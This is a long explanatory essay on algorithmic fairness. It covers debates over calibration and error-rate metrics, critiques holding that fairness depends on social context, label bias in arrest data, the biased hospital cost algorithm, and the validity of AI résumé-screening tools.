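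Passing a fairness test is weak evidence that a tool is fair if most unfair tools also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a tool is as likely to be fair as unfair, and that 90% of fair tools and 80% of unfair ones are calibrated by group. A pass raises the probability that the tool is fair from 50% to only 53%, while a failure raises the probability that it is unfair from 50% to 67%. If the developer forced the tool to be calibrated, it would pass whether or not it was fair, so the probability would stay at 50%.

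The first of these cases is probably close to the truth for many vendors, because tools are so often calibrated without anyone aiming for it. Fleisher cites the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan for this point. Passing a calibration test then does little to distinguish fair tools from unfair ones.

Hedden allows that a gap in false positive rates between groups may be some evidence of unfairness, but says the strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. In Broward County, unequal base rates would have produced most of the gap even in a tool with equal predictive values and true positive rates across groups, and the rest might come from differences in how risk is spread within each group.

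This creates a problem for Fleisher's treatment of COMPAS. In the consumer credit example, he says that unequal false positive rates are no evidence of unfairness when we expect calibration and know that base rates differ. Both conditions hold for COMPAS, yet he counts the gap there as strong enough evidence to outweigh calibration. The best way to reconcile these claims is to see that he is testing a different hypothesis for COMPAS, that the whole criminal justice system is fair. If it were, he says, Black and white defendants would have similar rearrest rates and similar false positive rates. The gap may be good evidence that something in that system is unjust, but little evidence about whether the tool added to the injustice.

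His reason for ranking the two results is also questionable. He says the false positive rate matters more because it tracks a more important concern, who bears the burden of needless detention. But the importance of a concern doesn't strengthen the evidence about it. The risk of needless detention is a good reason to investigate a small gap and to act before we are certain of its cause. To judge how likely that gap would be with a fair tool, the official still needs to know about the arrests, records and defendants behind the numbers.

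## What do critics say the definitions leave out, and is the argument sound?

Most of the unfair systems in the previous section had something wrong with the tool itself. The redlining bank deliberately used a crude score, and the college picked its Black students at random. Several critics argue that even a well-made tool that satisfies the right definition can be unfair, because fairness also depends on matters outside the tool, such as why the groups differ and what a court does to the people the tool flags.

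### Three versions of the argument

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, blame abstraction, the practice in computing of hiding most of a system's details so that a programmer can concentrate on one part. A researcher who defines fairness mathematically draws a boundary around the algorithm. Each person's score, outcome and group lie inside it, while the judge, the jail and the defendant's neighbourhood lie outside. The argument then goes roughly like this:

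1. Whether a decision is fair depends partly on its social setting.
2. A fairness definition refers only to scores, outcomes and groups.
3. The setting can change while the scores, outcomes and groups stay the same.
4. So a tool can satisfy the definition whether or not the decisions people make with it are fair.

Two counties could buy the same tool, which the vendor has tested once on a single set of old records, so every metric is the same for both. In one county, flagged defendants see a judge the next morning, with a lawyer who has read the file. In the other, they wait three weeks in jail and never learn that a tool scored them. The second county surely treats its defendants less fairly.

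Selbst and colleagues call such mistakes "traps", and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises several. An official who judged the two counties by their metrics alone would fall into the framing trap, which is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, when fairness can also depend on procedure and context, and people can dispute what it requires. The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best remedy involves no technology.

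Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, is more specific about what lies outside the boundary. He borrows a contrast from older debates about equality. Formal fairness concerns a single decision point and requires like treatment for people who are alike at that moment. A college satisfies it by judging every applicant on the same grades and test scores, even if the Black applicants had much worse schools. Substantive fairness concerns the inequality on either side of the decision, and whether the decision process reduces it or makes it worse. In outline, his argument is:

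1. A decision process is unjust if it adds to disadvantages that oppression has already caused.
2. Whether it does so depends on why the groups differed beforehand (upstream) and on what happens afterwards to people whom the process judges unfavourably (downstream).
3. Formal definitions cover only the decision point in between.
4. So a process can satisfy them and still be unjust.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reaches a stronger conclusion:

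1. Fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, which includes the organisation, the people it decides about and the society around them.
2. An algorithm is only one part of that system.
3. A part cannot have a property that belongs only to the whole.
4. So it is a category error to call an algorithm fair or unfair, much as it would be to ask how crowded one passenger is.

Selbst's and Green's arguments require only that passing a fairness test is not enough. A vendor could accept this and still claim that its tool is fair in a limited sense, but if Narayanan is right, the vendor cannot make even that claim.

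### A score that makes no mistakes

Green asks what would happen if a court had a perfectly accurate risk score. To put numbers on his case, take the base rates from the opening example, so that 50% of group A and 30% of group B would commit a crime if released. The court detains everyone whom the score flags:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a crime, detained | 500 | 300 |
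| Would commit a crime, released | 0 | 0 |
| Would not commit a crime, detained | 0 | 0 |
| Would not commit a crime, released | 500 | 700 |

Both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so the score satisfies separation. Everyone it flags would have committed a crime and nobody else would have, so it also satisfies sufficiency. Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility results. Yet the court detains 500 people per 1,000 in one group and 300 in the other.

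The imperfect tool in the opening example flagged the same numbers of people, but 320 of its 800 flags were mistakes. Perfect accuracy removes all 320, which is a great improvement for the people it spares, but the difference between the groups stays the same.

Green argues that this difference stems from past and present discrimination in the United States, which created conditions that put Black people at higher risk of committing crimes, beyond any bias in whom the police arrest. Detention then takes away defendants' freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces their chances of employment. On his view, a court that used the perfect score would appear fair but would in effect punish Black communities for conditions that others had unjustly imposed on them.

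The difference violates one fairness definition, demographic parity, because the score flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other. A perfect score flags a share of each group equal to that group's base rate, so any gap in base rates violates demographic parity by the same amount. The case therefore counts against separation and sufficiency, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Green notes that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues call metrics with this feature "bias preserving", because they take existing social conditions as a neutral baseline.

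A court could not rely on demographic parity, because a fair programme can fail it too. Suppose the same table describes houses. Group A is 1,000 Black-owned houses, 500 of which contain lead paint, and group B is 1,000 white-owned houses, 300 of which do. A perfect test finds every house with lead, and the city cleans them all for free. The numbers are the same as in the court example, so demographic parity fails again, but nobody has a complaint. If past discrimination put Black families in the worse houses, the programme even helps to undo the damage.

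The two cases make a stronger argument together than either does alone, because any statistic an auditor could compute from the four rows has the same value for the court and the city. The cases differ in what happens to the people flagged. An auditor could note whether a flag is a benefit or a burden, but that information would come from knowledge of the institution, which the critics say the definitions leave out.

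Imposing demographic parity on the court wouldn't obviously help either. To lower group A's detention rate to 30%, the court would have to release 200 people who would each commit a crime. To raise group B's rate to 50%, it would have to jail 200 people who would do nothing wrong, which would satisfy demographic parity while doing more harm than before.

A defender of the court could make the more serious reply that the detentions prevent crimes, and prevent more of them in group A. If most victims live near the offenders, group A may have the most to gain from the policy. Green cites research on American defendants which found that detention reduces crime in the short term but makes the people detained more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. His case depends heavily on this finding, because if detention made Black neighbourhoods much safer, it would be harder to say that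 the perfect score simply adds to their disadvantages.

Green suggests that, before cases reach court, governments could reduce the difference in risk through education, welfare and affordable housing, or decriminalise some behaviour that legislators made illegal to subjugate minorities. Courts could detain fewer people or respond to high risk with support. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in recidivism.

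He calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which is only partly true. Closing the gap in base rates would remove the condition that makes the definitions conflict, but an imperfect tool still might not satisfy them all, since Hedden's two rooms of coins had equal base rates and unequal error rates. Making detention rarer or less harmful would not resolve the mathematical conflict, though it would matter less which definition a court violates.

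Green thinks the formal definitions are appropriate when the differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not reinforce one. He expects few high-stakes decisions to meet both conditions.

### Complaints that compare no groups

The perfect score still leaves a difference between groups that people could object to. Narayanan imagines a case without one, asking whether it would be just for courts to use COMPAS if ProPublica had investigated it and found no racial disparity of any kind.

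Racial parity would leave some objections unanswered. One is that the state should not lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Detaining a defendant because of a risk score is meant to prevent future crime, and critics say it fails to treat the defendant as a responsible agent who might choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but he argues that the dispute matters and that racial parity wouldn't resolve it.

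Another objection is that no tool may be able to identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. The opening section set the risk threshold at the harm of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. If detention is twice as bad as the crime, the threshold is 200%, and no defendant can reach it, however accurate the score. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, every flag that leads to detention is a mistake, even when the person would have committed a crime, and false positive rates don't count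 those cases.

People can also object to how a court reaches its decision. Suppose a clerk has attached another man's conviction to a defendant's file, and the tool flags him because of it. Even if the tool has a false positive rate of 17% in every group, that doesn't help him. He needs an explanation to find the mistake and an appeal to have it corrected. Even a defendant whom the tool has scored correctly might reasonably expect the court to give him its reasons before it jails him.

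Narayanan observes that such protections have often been missing where governments used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. He thinks campaigners have found it much easier to get organisations to fix statistical disparities than to provide meaningful appeals, partly because appeals require staff, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate. Some vendors promise full automation but, when errors emerge, point to fine print that makes a human responsible for the final decision.

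Fairness metrics miss all these complaints because every definition requires two numbers to be equal, and equal numbers remain equal if a court treats everybody worse in the same way. Narayanan credits Deborah Hellman with the underlying distinction between how the state treats defendants relative to one another and what it owes each defendant regardless of how it treats the others.

An auditor could account for part of the appeals process by measuring errors after appeals instead of before. Successful appeals would then lower the error rates, and if white defendants had better lawyers, that advantage might show up as a gap in error rates between groups. But if a court refused to explain its decisions to anyone, and this made them no less accurate, the error rates would not change.

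Narayanan also describes an inequality between groups that the definitions miss for a different reason. Employers use automated video interviews and computer games to screen applicants for jobs in shops and call centres, but rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build such tools. He thinks it demeaning for applicants to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score, and this burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. A fairness definition compares people assessed by the same tool, so it does not measure how rarely some groups have to face the tool at all.

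### Is it a category error to call an algorithm fair?

All this supports the claim that a tool's metrics cover only part of what matters, but not yet the claim that an algorithm cannot be fair or unfair. Narayanan defends the second claim, and Selbst and colleagues also make it when they call it a category error to talk about fairness apart from a social context.

The weak point is the premise that a part cannot have a property of the whole. People regularly call parts of a system unfair because of what they contribute to it. An exam question on a topic that only one class has studied is unfair, even though the fairness of the pupils' treatment also depends on the marking and on how the school uses the results. If a programmer added two points to every Black defendant's score, it would be strange to defend the score by saying that only whole court systems can be unfair.

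Narayanan seems to accept this in practice. He says we can adequately understand a few cases as discriminatory algorithms, including a CV screener that Amazon scrapped because of gender bias. He also stands by the view in his textbook with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that may alert us to discrimination in the wider system. That is close to Fleisher's account of metrics as evidence. A diagnostic is useful only if it has some connection with the condition it is meant to detect.

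His argument works better as a dilemma. Someone who calls an algorithm fair may mean only that it has certain statistical properties, which Narayanan thinks have a tenuous connection with what happens to people. Or they may mean that the whole decision process is fair, which they cannot establish by examining the algorithm. This is a good argument against a vendor who proves the statistical claim and advertises the broader one. But the connection between the statistical properties and what happens to people is weaker in some systems than in others, so someone has to investigate it for each system.

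Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, takes a position between these two options. According to Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, she considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". In her view, fairness exists only in a context and with respect to something, so a system can be fair in some respects without being fair as a whole. An official could make a modest but meaningful claim, such as that a score is fair with respect to false positives among defendants in this county's bail hearings.

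It is difficult to decide how much context to include. Mitchell's view becomes hard to distinguish from Narayanan's if the context includes the jail, the lawyers and the neighbourhood's history. But if it includes only the false positives, a reader may wonder why we should use the word "fair" instead of just reporting the rates.

### Is the rest a separate question of justice?

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, agrees with Narayanan that an algorithm is neither fair nor unfair in itself and becomes open to moral judgement once people use it, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that there is a single formal criterion of non-discrimination for a tool with a legitimate purpose, and that everything Green describes upstream and downstream belongs to another subject.

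Hinsch's criterion is that predictive values should be equal across groups, which is a form of sufficiency. He rejects separation as a rival because a false positive rate describes people known not to have the outcome, and nobody needs a score for someone whose outcome they already know. In his example, an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of being wrongly stopped. The security staff don't know he has no bomb, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what other people know about themselves. In the COMPAS dispute, this favors the judge's perspective over the defendant's.

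He also argues that even equal error rates are hard to interpret alone, because a difference in base rates may happen to cancel out a difference in predictive values. An auditor has to check the predictive values to see whether this has happened.

Hinsch then adds two requirements of distributive justice. First, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate to what the tool achieves. For example, a lender that relies on credit history gives low scores to young people who have not had time to build one, and we can ask whether the gain in accuracy justifies that burden. Second, the burdens must be compatible with a just distribution across society. Women might remain rare in senior management even if every promotion were fair, which would still be a concern, partly because senior managers make decisions that affect everyone else.

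If we apply Hinsch's view to the perfect score, the court's procedure does not discriminate, but its results may be unjust. On Green's view, the procedure is formally fair but substantively unjust. The two disagree mainly about what the word "fair" should apply to. Hinsch says that a full moral evaluation must cover both procedure and distribution, so he does not deny that a tool can satisfy its formal criterion as part of an unjust practice.

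His division is still useful in practice because it helps show who has to act. A vendor can often correct unequal predictive values, but only a legislature or a court can change the grounds for jailing people.

But the division is not as clean as he suggests. The redlining bank from the previous section satisfies his criterion exactly, because its scores mean the same for Black and white applicants. Hinsch can condemn the bank for its racist purpose, or for failing his further requirement that a tool be reasonably accurate, but either objection relies on a requirement other than the formula. He would also have to call Hedden's coin algorithm discriminatory because its predictive values are unequal, although it makes the best possible use of every coin's true bias.

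His scheme also has no obvious place for the man with someone else's conviction on his file. Its procedural requirements are a legitimate purpose and equal treatment, and the court may satisfy both. Its distributive requirements concern the size and spread of burdens. Neither set includes explanation or appeal, which most lawyers would consider central to a fair procedure.

### Do formal measures expose what discretion hides?

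Another reply is that the definitions are narrow but can still be a good guide to reform. Green attributes it to a 2019 paper by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who argue that algorithms let us "precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals" and force us to be more explicit about our principles. As Raghavan pointed out, a judge who decides by intuition faces the same conflicts but leaves no record of them. An incomplete formal measure may be much better than none if the alternative is unrecorded discretion.

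Green has two answers. First, the choice between separation and sufficiency is a poor one because both are limited ideals. A court that pursued separation by setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often break American law on disparate treatment, and even if it succeeded, it would do nothing about the harm that accurate predictions cause. Second, the trade-offs look unavoidable only because the analyst assumes that a court must either release people or detain them, and leaves out reforms that would change those options.

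The second answer is more interesting, but it applies to how people use formal methods, not to the methods themselves. The calculation in the opening section gave the court two options, detention and release. Suppose preventing a crime counts as +10 and detention as −5, so that the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. Now suppose the court can also release defendants with practical support, which counts as −1 and prevents half of the crimes. With a risk of r, detention is worth 10r − 5 and support is worth 5r − 1. Support is then better than plain release above a risk of 20%, and detention is better than support only above 80%. The court should therefore release defendants with a risk between 50% and 80%, whom it would have detained when it had only two options.

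So a formal analysis can represent a downstream reform, and even provide a good argument for it, once somebody has thought to include it. Green is right that nothing in a fairness metric would prompt anyone to include it. An auditor could compare error rates at every threshold from 0% to 100% without learning that a third option existed.

Narayanan also questions whether algorithms make values explicit. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value as they choose between particular policies, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for a policy that serves them. But someone has to set an algorithm's goal in advance. If the officials can't state one, the most persistent party may get its way, or an engineer may pick whatever is technically convenient.

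Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where the move to algorithms has favoured goals such as saving the most lives over other considerations, apparently without much public awareness or debate. The weights in such a system are written down, unlike a surgeon's judgement, but the public benefits only if someone reads them and has the power to object. Narayanan still wants people to quantify more of the decision system, using cost-benefit analysis to examine questions such as where to set thresholds and what appeals cost.

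### Repair in place of fairness

Some critics think widening the analysis is not enough. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue that efforts to make algorithms fair perpetually fail, and they want to replace fairness with "algorithmic reparation", which aims at repair and redress. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) had earlier argued in *Algorithmic Reparation* that machine learning outcomes consistently reflect and amplify structural inequalities, and that mathematical corrections always fall short.

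The perfect score shows why this idea is appealing. If injustice produced the difference between 50% and 30%, a system that treats the two groups evenly from now on will leave that difference in place. Similarly, a debtor doesn't repay a debt by treating the creditor like everyone else from now on.

Such proposals face serious practical obstacles. Green points out that they give up sufficiency in favour of other measures, which American anti-discrimination law would generally forbid. It is also unclear how much repair any one organisation owes. In 2016 a Bloomberg investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan considers Amazon's approach unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but asks how far the company is responsible for remedying centuries of injustice,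 and who should decide. A researcher could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan thinks the question should be settled through democratic politics, where, in the United States at least, redistribution is broadly unpopular.

A programme of repair would aim to narrow the gaps between groups in people's lives, rather than to achieve equality at the point of decision, but it would still need group statistics. To find out whether a lender was undoing the effects of redlining, for example, someone would have to compare approvals and defaults by race over time.

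### Do fairness metrics get in the way of reform?

The example of the court and the city with identical tables is enough to show that fairness metrics are incomplete, because the same numbers can come from a just practice and an unjust one. No thought experiment can establish that the metrics do harm, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

Green writes that risk assessments legitimise detaining people because of their risk and hinder less punitive alternatives. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage". He suggests that employers buy automated screening tools partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose good employees, and that fairness work then patches the tools. He also points out that vendors of hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work.

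This is evidence that vendors find audits useful, but it does not show that employers would have reformed their hiring without them. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements forestall deeper reforms, and that he is unsure whether fairness work in these areas is harmful or merely ineffective.

To test this, researchers could compare similar counties, some of which had adopted a risk score after it passed a fairness test, and record how many people each county detained and which reforms it enacted. A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Many American courts adopted risk scores as part of a reform programme, so those counties may have been more inclined to reform from the start. The evidence would be more convincing if a state had made its counties adopt the score at different times, for reasons unrelated to local politics. Researchers would also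 have to separate the effect of the fairness test from the effect of the score itself, which may entrench detention whether or not it has been tested.

The claim about legitimacy is easier to study, because it concerns what people believe. An experimenter could describe a county's detention policy to a large sample of voters, tell a random half that the risk score had passed a test for racial fairness, and ask everyone whether they supported the policy and would pay for alternatives. If those who heard about the test were more willing to accept detention and less willing to fund alternatives, Green's worry would have some support. Legislative records could provide further evidence, for example if lawmakers cited a passing result as their reason for dropping a bill.

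There is also some reason to expect the opposite effect. ProPublica's article about a failed fairness test drew a great deal of attention to risk scores that few people had heard of. Green himself lists it among the analyses that could help to justify structural reform. Perhaps failed tests make people angry and passed tests reassure them. A study that combined the two might then find no effect on reform, even though each result had a large one.

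## Can a tool pass a fairness test and still not measure what it should?

Green's perfect risk score picked out exactly the people who would commit a crime. Nobody could build or test such a score with real court records, because those records show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. ProPublica also counted arrests when it checked the scores.

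The two sides in that dispute disagreed about which statistic to compare, but both treated the arrest record as the truth about who had reoffended. Most fairness metrics require the same assumption. False positive rates, predictive values and calibration all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can't reveal faults in the record. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but only because it doesn't use outcomes.

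### Arrests and crimes

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a crime. The police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 300 of its offenders but only 200 of group B's. They never arrest an innocent person. A tool then predicts these arrests perfectly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 200 |
| True positive rate, counting arrests | 100% | 100% |
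| False positive rate, counting arrests | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, counting crimes | 75% | 50% |
| Unflagged people who commit a crime | 100 of 700 (14%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

The tool satisfies both separation and sufficiency when the outcome is arrest, but it misses a quarter of the people in group A who commit crimes and half of those in group B. A court that detained everyone it flagged would jail 50% more people from group A than from group B, although both groups offend equally often. An auditor who had only the court's records would attribute the difference to base rates.

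*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The gap probably varies by crime, since police mostly find drug offences by looking for them, whereas victims report burglaries.

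A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this problem label bias. They show that it can cause a model to make worse predictions when given more information. If two defendants have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area probably committed fewer crimes, and so is probably less likely to commit another. But the heavier policing also makes a new arrest more likely. If crime varies little between neighbourhoods, a model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests better but crimes worse than one that leaves it out.

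They tested this on the records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Since nobody knows which of those people offended again, they had to simulate reoffending under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is true.

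### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach describe the problem using terms from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are a meaningful and useful measure of the construct. No single test establishes it, so researchers have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

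Some of that evidence concerns whether a measure's content matches the idea it stands for. Arrests match reoffending imperfectly because they include false arrests and leave out crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Researchers can also check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, but this can mislead them if the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. Checking whether a measure relates to other facts as it should is often more revealing. For example, if a score is supposed to measure how much care people need, people with the same score should be about equally ill.

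A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. If women's ratings varied just as erratically as men's, a comparison between the two groups could still make the model look fair.

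Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct, and a contested one, so a metric can at best measure one view of it.

### The hospital score

The best-known failure of construct validity involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital, which ran a programme that gave such patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Unusually, they could see the algorithm's inputs and predictions as well as what later happened to the patients.

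The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995, so the score was calibrated by group, at least for cost. The researchers then ran the same comparison using the number of active chronic conditions. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

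The two results differ because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to underestimate how ill they were. The vendor had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the underestimate.

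In the first of two estimates of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result would be hard to match with a real prediction, because the swap relies on illnesses that the hospital recorded only later.

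They also trained new models to predict different outcomes, which is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions made the model modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but for 14.8% of all chronic conditions instead of 10.5%.

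This study also supports measurement, though people often cite it as a warning about fairness tests. An auditor who had given up comparing groups would have missed the algorithm's fault. The researchers found it by repeating the calibration check across groups that had made the algorithm look fair, but with a different outcome measure.

An ordinary check of construct validity could have caught this problem if it included the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made. Jacobs and Wallach's version does, and they use this algorithm as an example of a tool that fails it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* claims that a conventional check would have approved cost as a measure. That may be true of a check that covers only whether hospitals record costs reliably and whether sicker people cost more, since both are true.

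The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build on this experiment in a future version, so the figure doesn't describe what hospitals went on to use.

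New York regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth, the company behind the algorithm. According to Government Technology, they wrote that the algorithm "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the regulators told the company to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. A vendor could answer such a demand with an honest calibration test on costs, so a regulator should specify which outcome the proof must use.

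Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their records, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to train two models to predict cost. The model that ignored past spending and demographics found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, at every programme size. A developer stuck with a flawed target can therefore limit the damage by leaving out some inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for spotting a distorted outcome in as few as 1,024 records.

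That method compares several outcomes that a hospital already records. A court usually has only arrests and convictions to compare, because undetected crimes aren't recorded. When researchers can't find the true outcome for even a small sample of people, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend checking how the conclusions change under a range of plausible assumptions.

### A lottery that passes

A tool can also pass while measuring nothing at all. Take the two groups from the opening example, in which 50% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome, and flag people by drawing lots, so that everyone has a 40% chance. On average, the results are:

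| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The lottery satisfies demographic parity and separation whatever probability it uses, because the draw does not depend on a person's group or outcome. It fails predictive parity here only because the groups' base rates differ.

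Calibration doesn't guarantee that a tool is useful. If a developer gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, the scores would be perfectly calibrated by group but would not distinguish between any two people in the same group.

A vendor who sold employers a lottery as a test of ability would be cheating them, even if the lottery did well in a bias audit. A lottery may still be a fair way to share out a scarce good.

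### Do hiring tools measure ability?

Narayanan thinks some hiring products are not much better than this, and has called them elaborate random number generators. As far as he knows, vendors of machine learning tools for hiring have never allowed an independent audit of validity, as opposed to bias. He cites Raji and colleagues (2022) on the possibility that many of these products don't work. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), Raghavan and colleagues examined vendors' own fairness claims in 2020 and found limited evidence that could not be compared between vendors.

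Outsiders have tested only a few of these tools. In 2021 reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting examined Retorio, which assesses applicants from videos. Narayanan reports that the same video received a much higher score when the reporters digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate or glasses to the candidate's face. A bookshelf should make no difference, although the test doesn't establish how well Retorio's scores predict job performance. A bias audit might not detect this fault, since men and women may be equally likely to have a bookshelf behind them.

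Researchers can test language models more easily, because anyone can give one a résumé. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the free versions of eight AI platforms in two experiments. The first looked for bias by changing only the names on résumés. The second used résumés that did not fit the job or that used keywords to try to get a higher rating. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to tell relevant from irrelevant experience, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". These models all gave different ratings to the strong, middling and weak résumés in the first experiment, so their ratings were not purely random. But they appeared fair partly because they did not judge applicants very well.

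In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models without knowing how any applicant would perform. They took 186 real job descriptions and wrote a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some of those qualifications to make a worse candidate, or added preferred ones to make a better candidate. A good screener should always pick the better candidate, and should decline to choose between equally qualified candidates who differ only in race or sex.

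Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. The models also often chose between equal candidates when they should have abstained, and for some jobs, such as software engineering, some favoured Black and female candidates. Larger and newer models were generally better at picking the stronger candidate, so today's models would probably do better than those in the study.

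Castleman and colleagues' measures also show why an auditor needs more than one of them. They count a screener that has to choose as unbiased if it picks each group about half the time from pairs of equal candidates. A coin toss would pass that test but would pick the better of two unequal candidates only half the time. A screener that always abstained would be correct on every equal pair but would never identify the better candidate in an unequal one.

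A screener can also be competent but inconsistent. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports tests of several small open models on résumés that varied in presentation but not in the candidate's competence. The models with more valid judgements were not necessarily more stable. Simple keyword-matching formulas reversed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but according to the study, that stability alone is not a reason to treat them as better screeners.

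None of this shows that the candidates a model prefers do the job better. Castleman and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, and say it is unclear whether AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that outsiders can verify.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An employer who wants to check whether a tool predicts job performance cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have done. Similarly, lenders see repayments only from people they lent to, and courts see reoffending only by people they released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It means that auditors estimate error rates from a sample that earlier decisions have filtered.

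Suppose a bail tool scores 600 harmless defendants in each of two groups. It wrongly flags 240 in group A and 120 in group B, so the true false positive rates are 40% and 20%. Judges release all of them except 150 of the flagged defendants in group A. Those 150 have no chance to prove the tool wrong while in jail, so they drop out of the data. The auditor sees 90 wrongly flagged people out of 450 in group A and 120 out of 600 in group B. Both rates are 20%, so the tool passes a test for equal false positive rates.

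In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues work out when results from a filtered sample apply to everyone. For the best possible predictor, calibration carries over if the filtering depended only on information the predictor uses. Equal error rates carry over much less often.

In the bail example, if judges released the same share of flagged defendants in group A whether or not those defendants would reoffend, the reoffending rate would be the same among released flagged defendants as among all flagged defendants. The auditor's predictive values would then be right even though the false positive rates were wrong. But judges also notice things that a tool does not record, such as a letter from an employer. If those things help predict reoffending, the predictive values may be wrong too.

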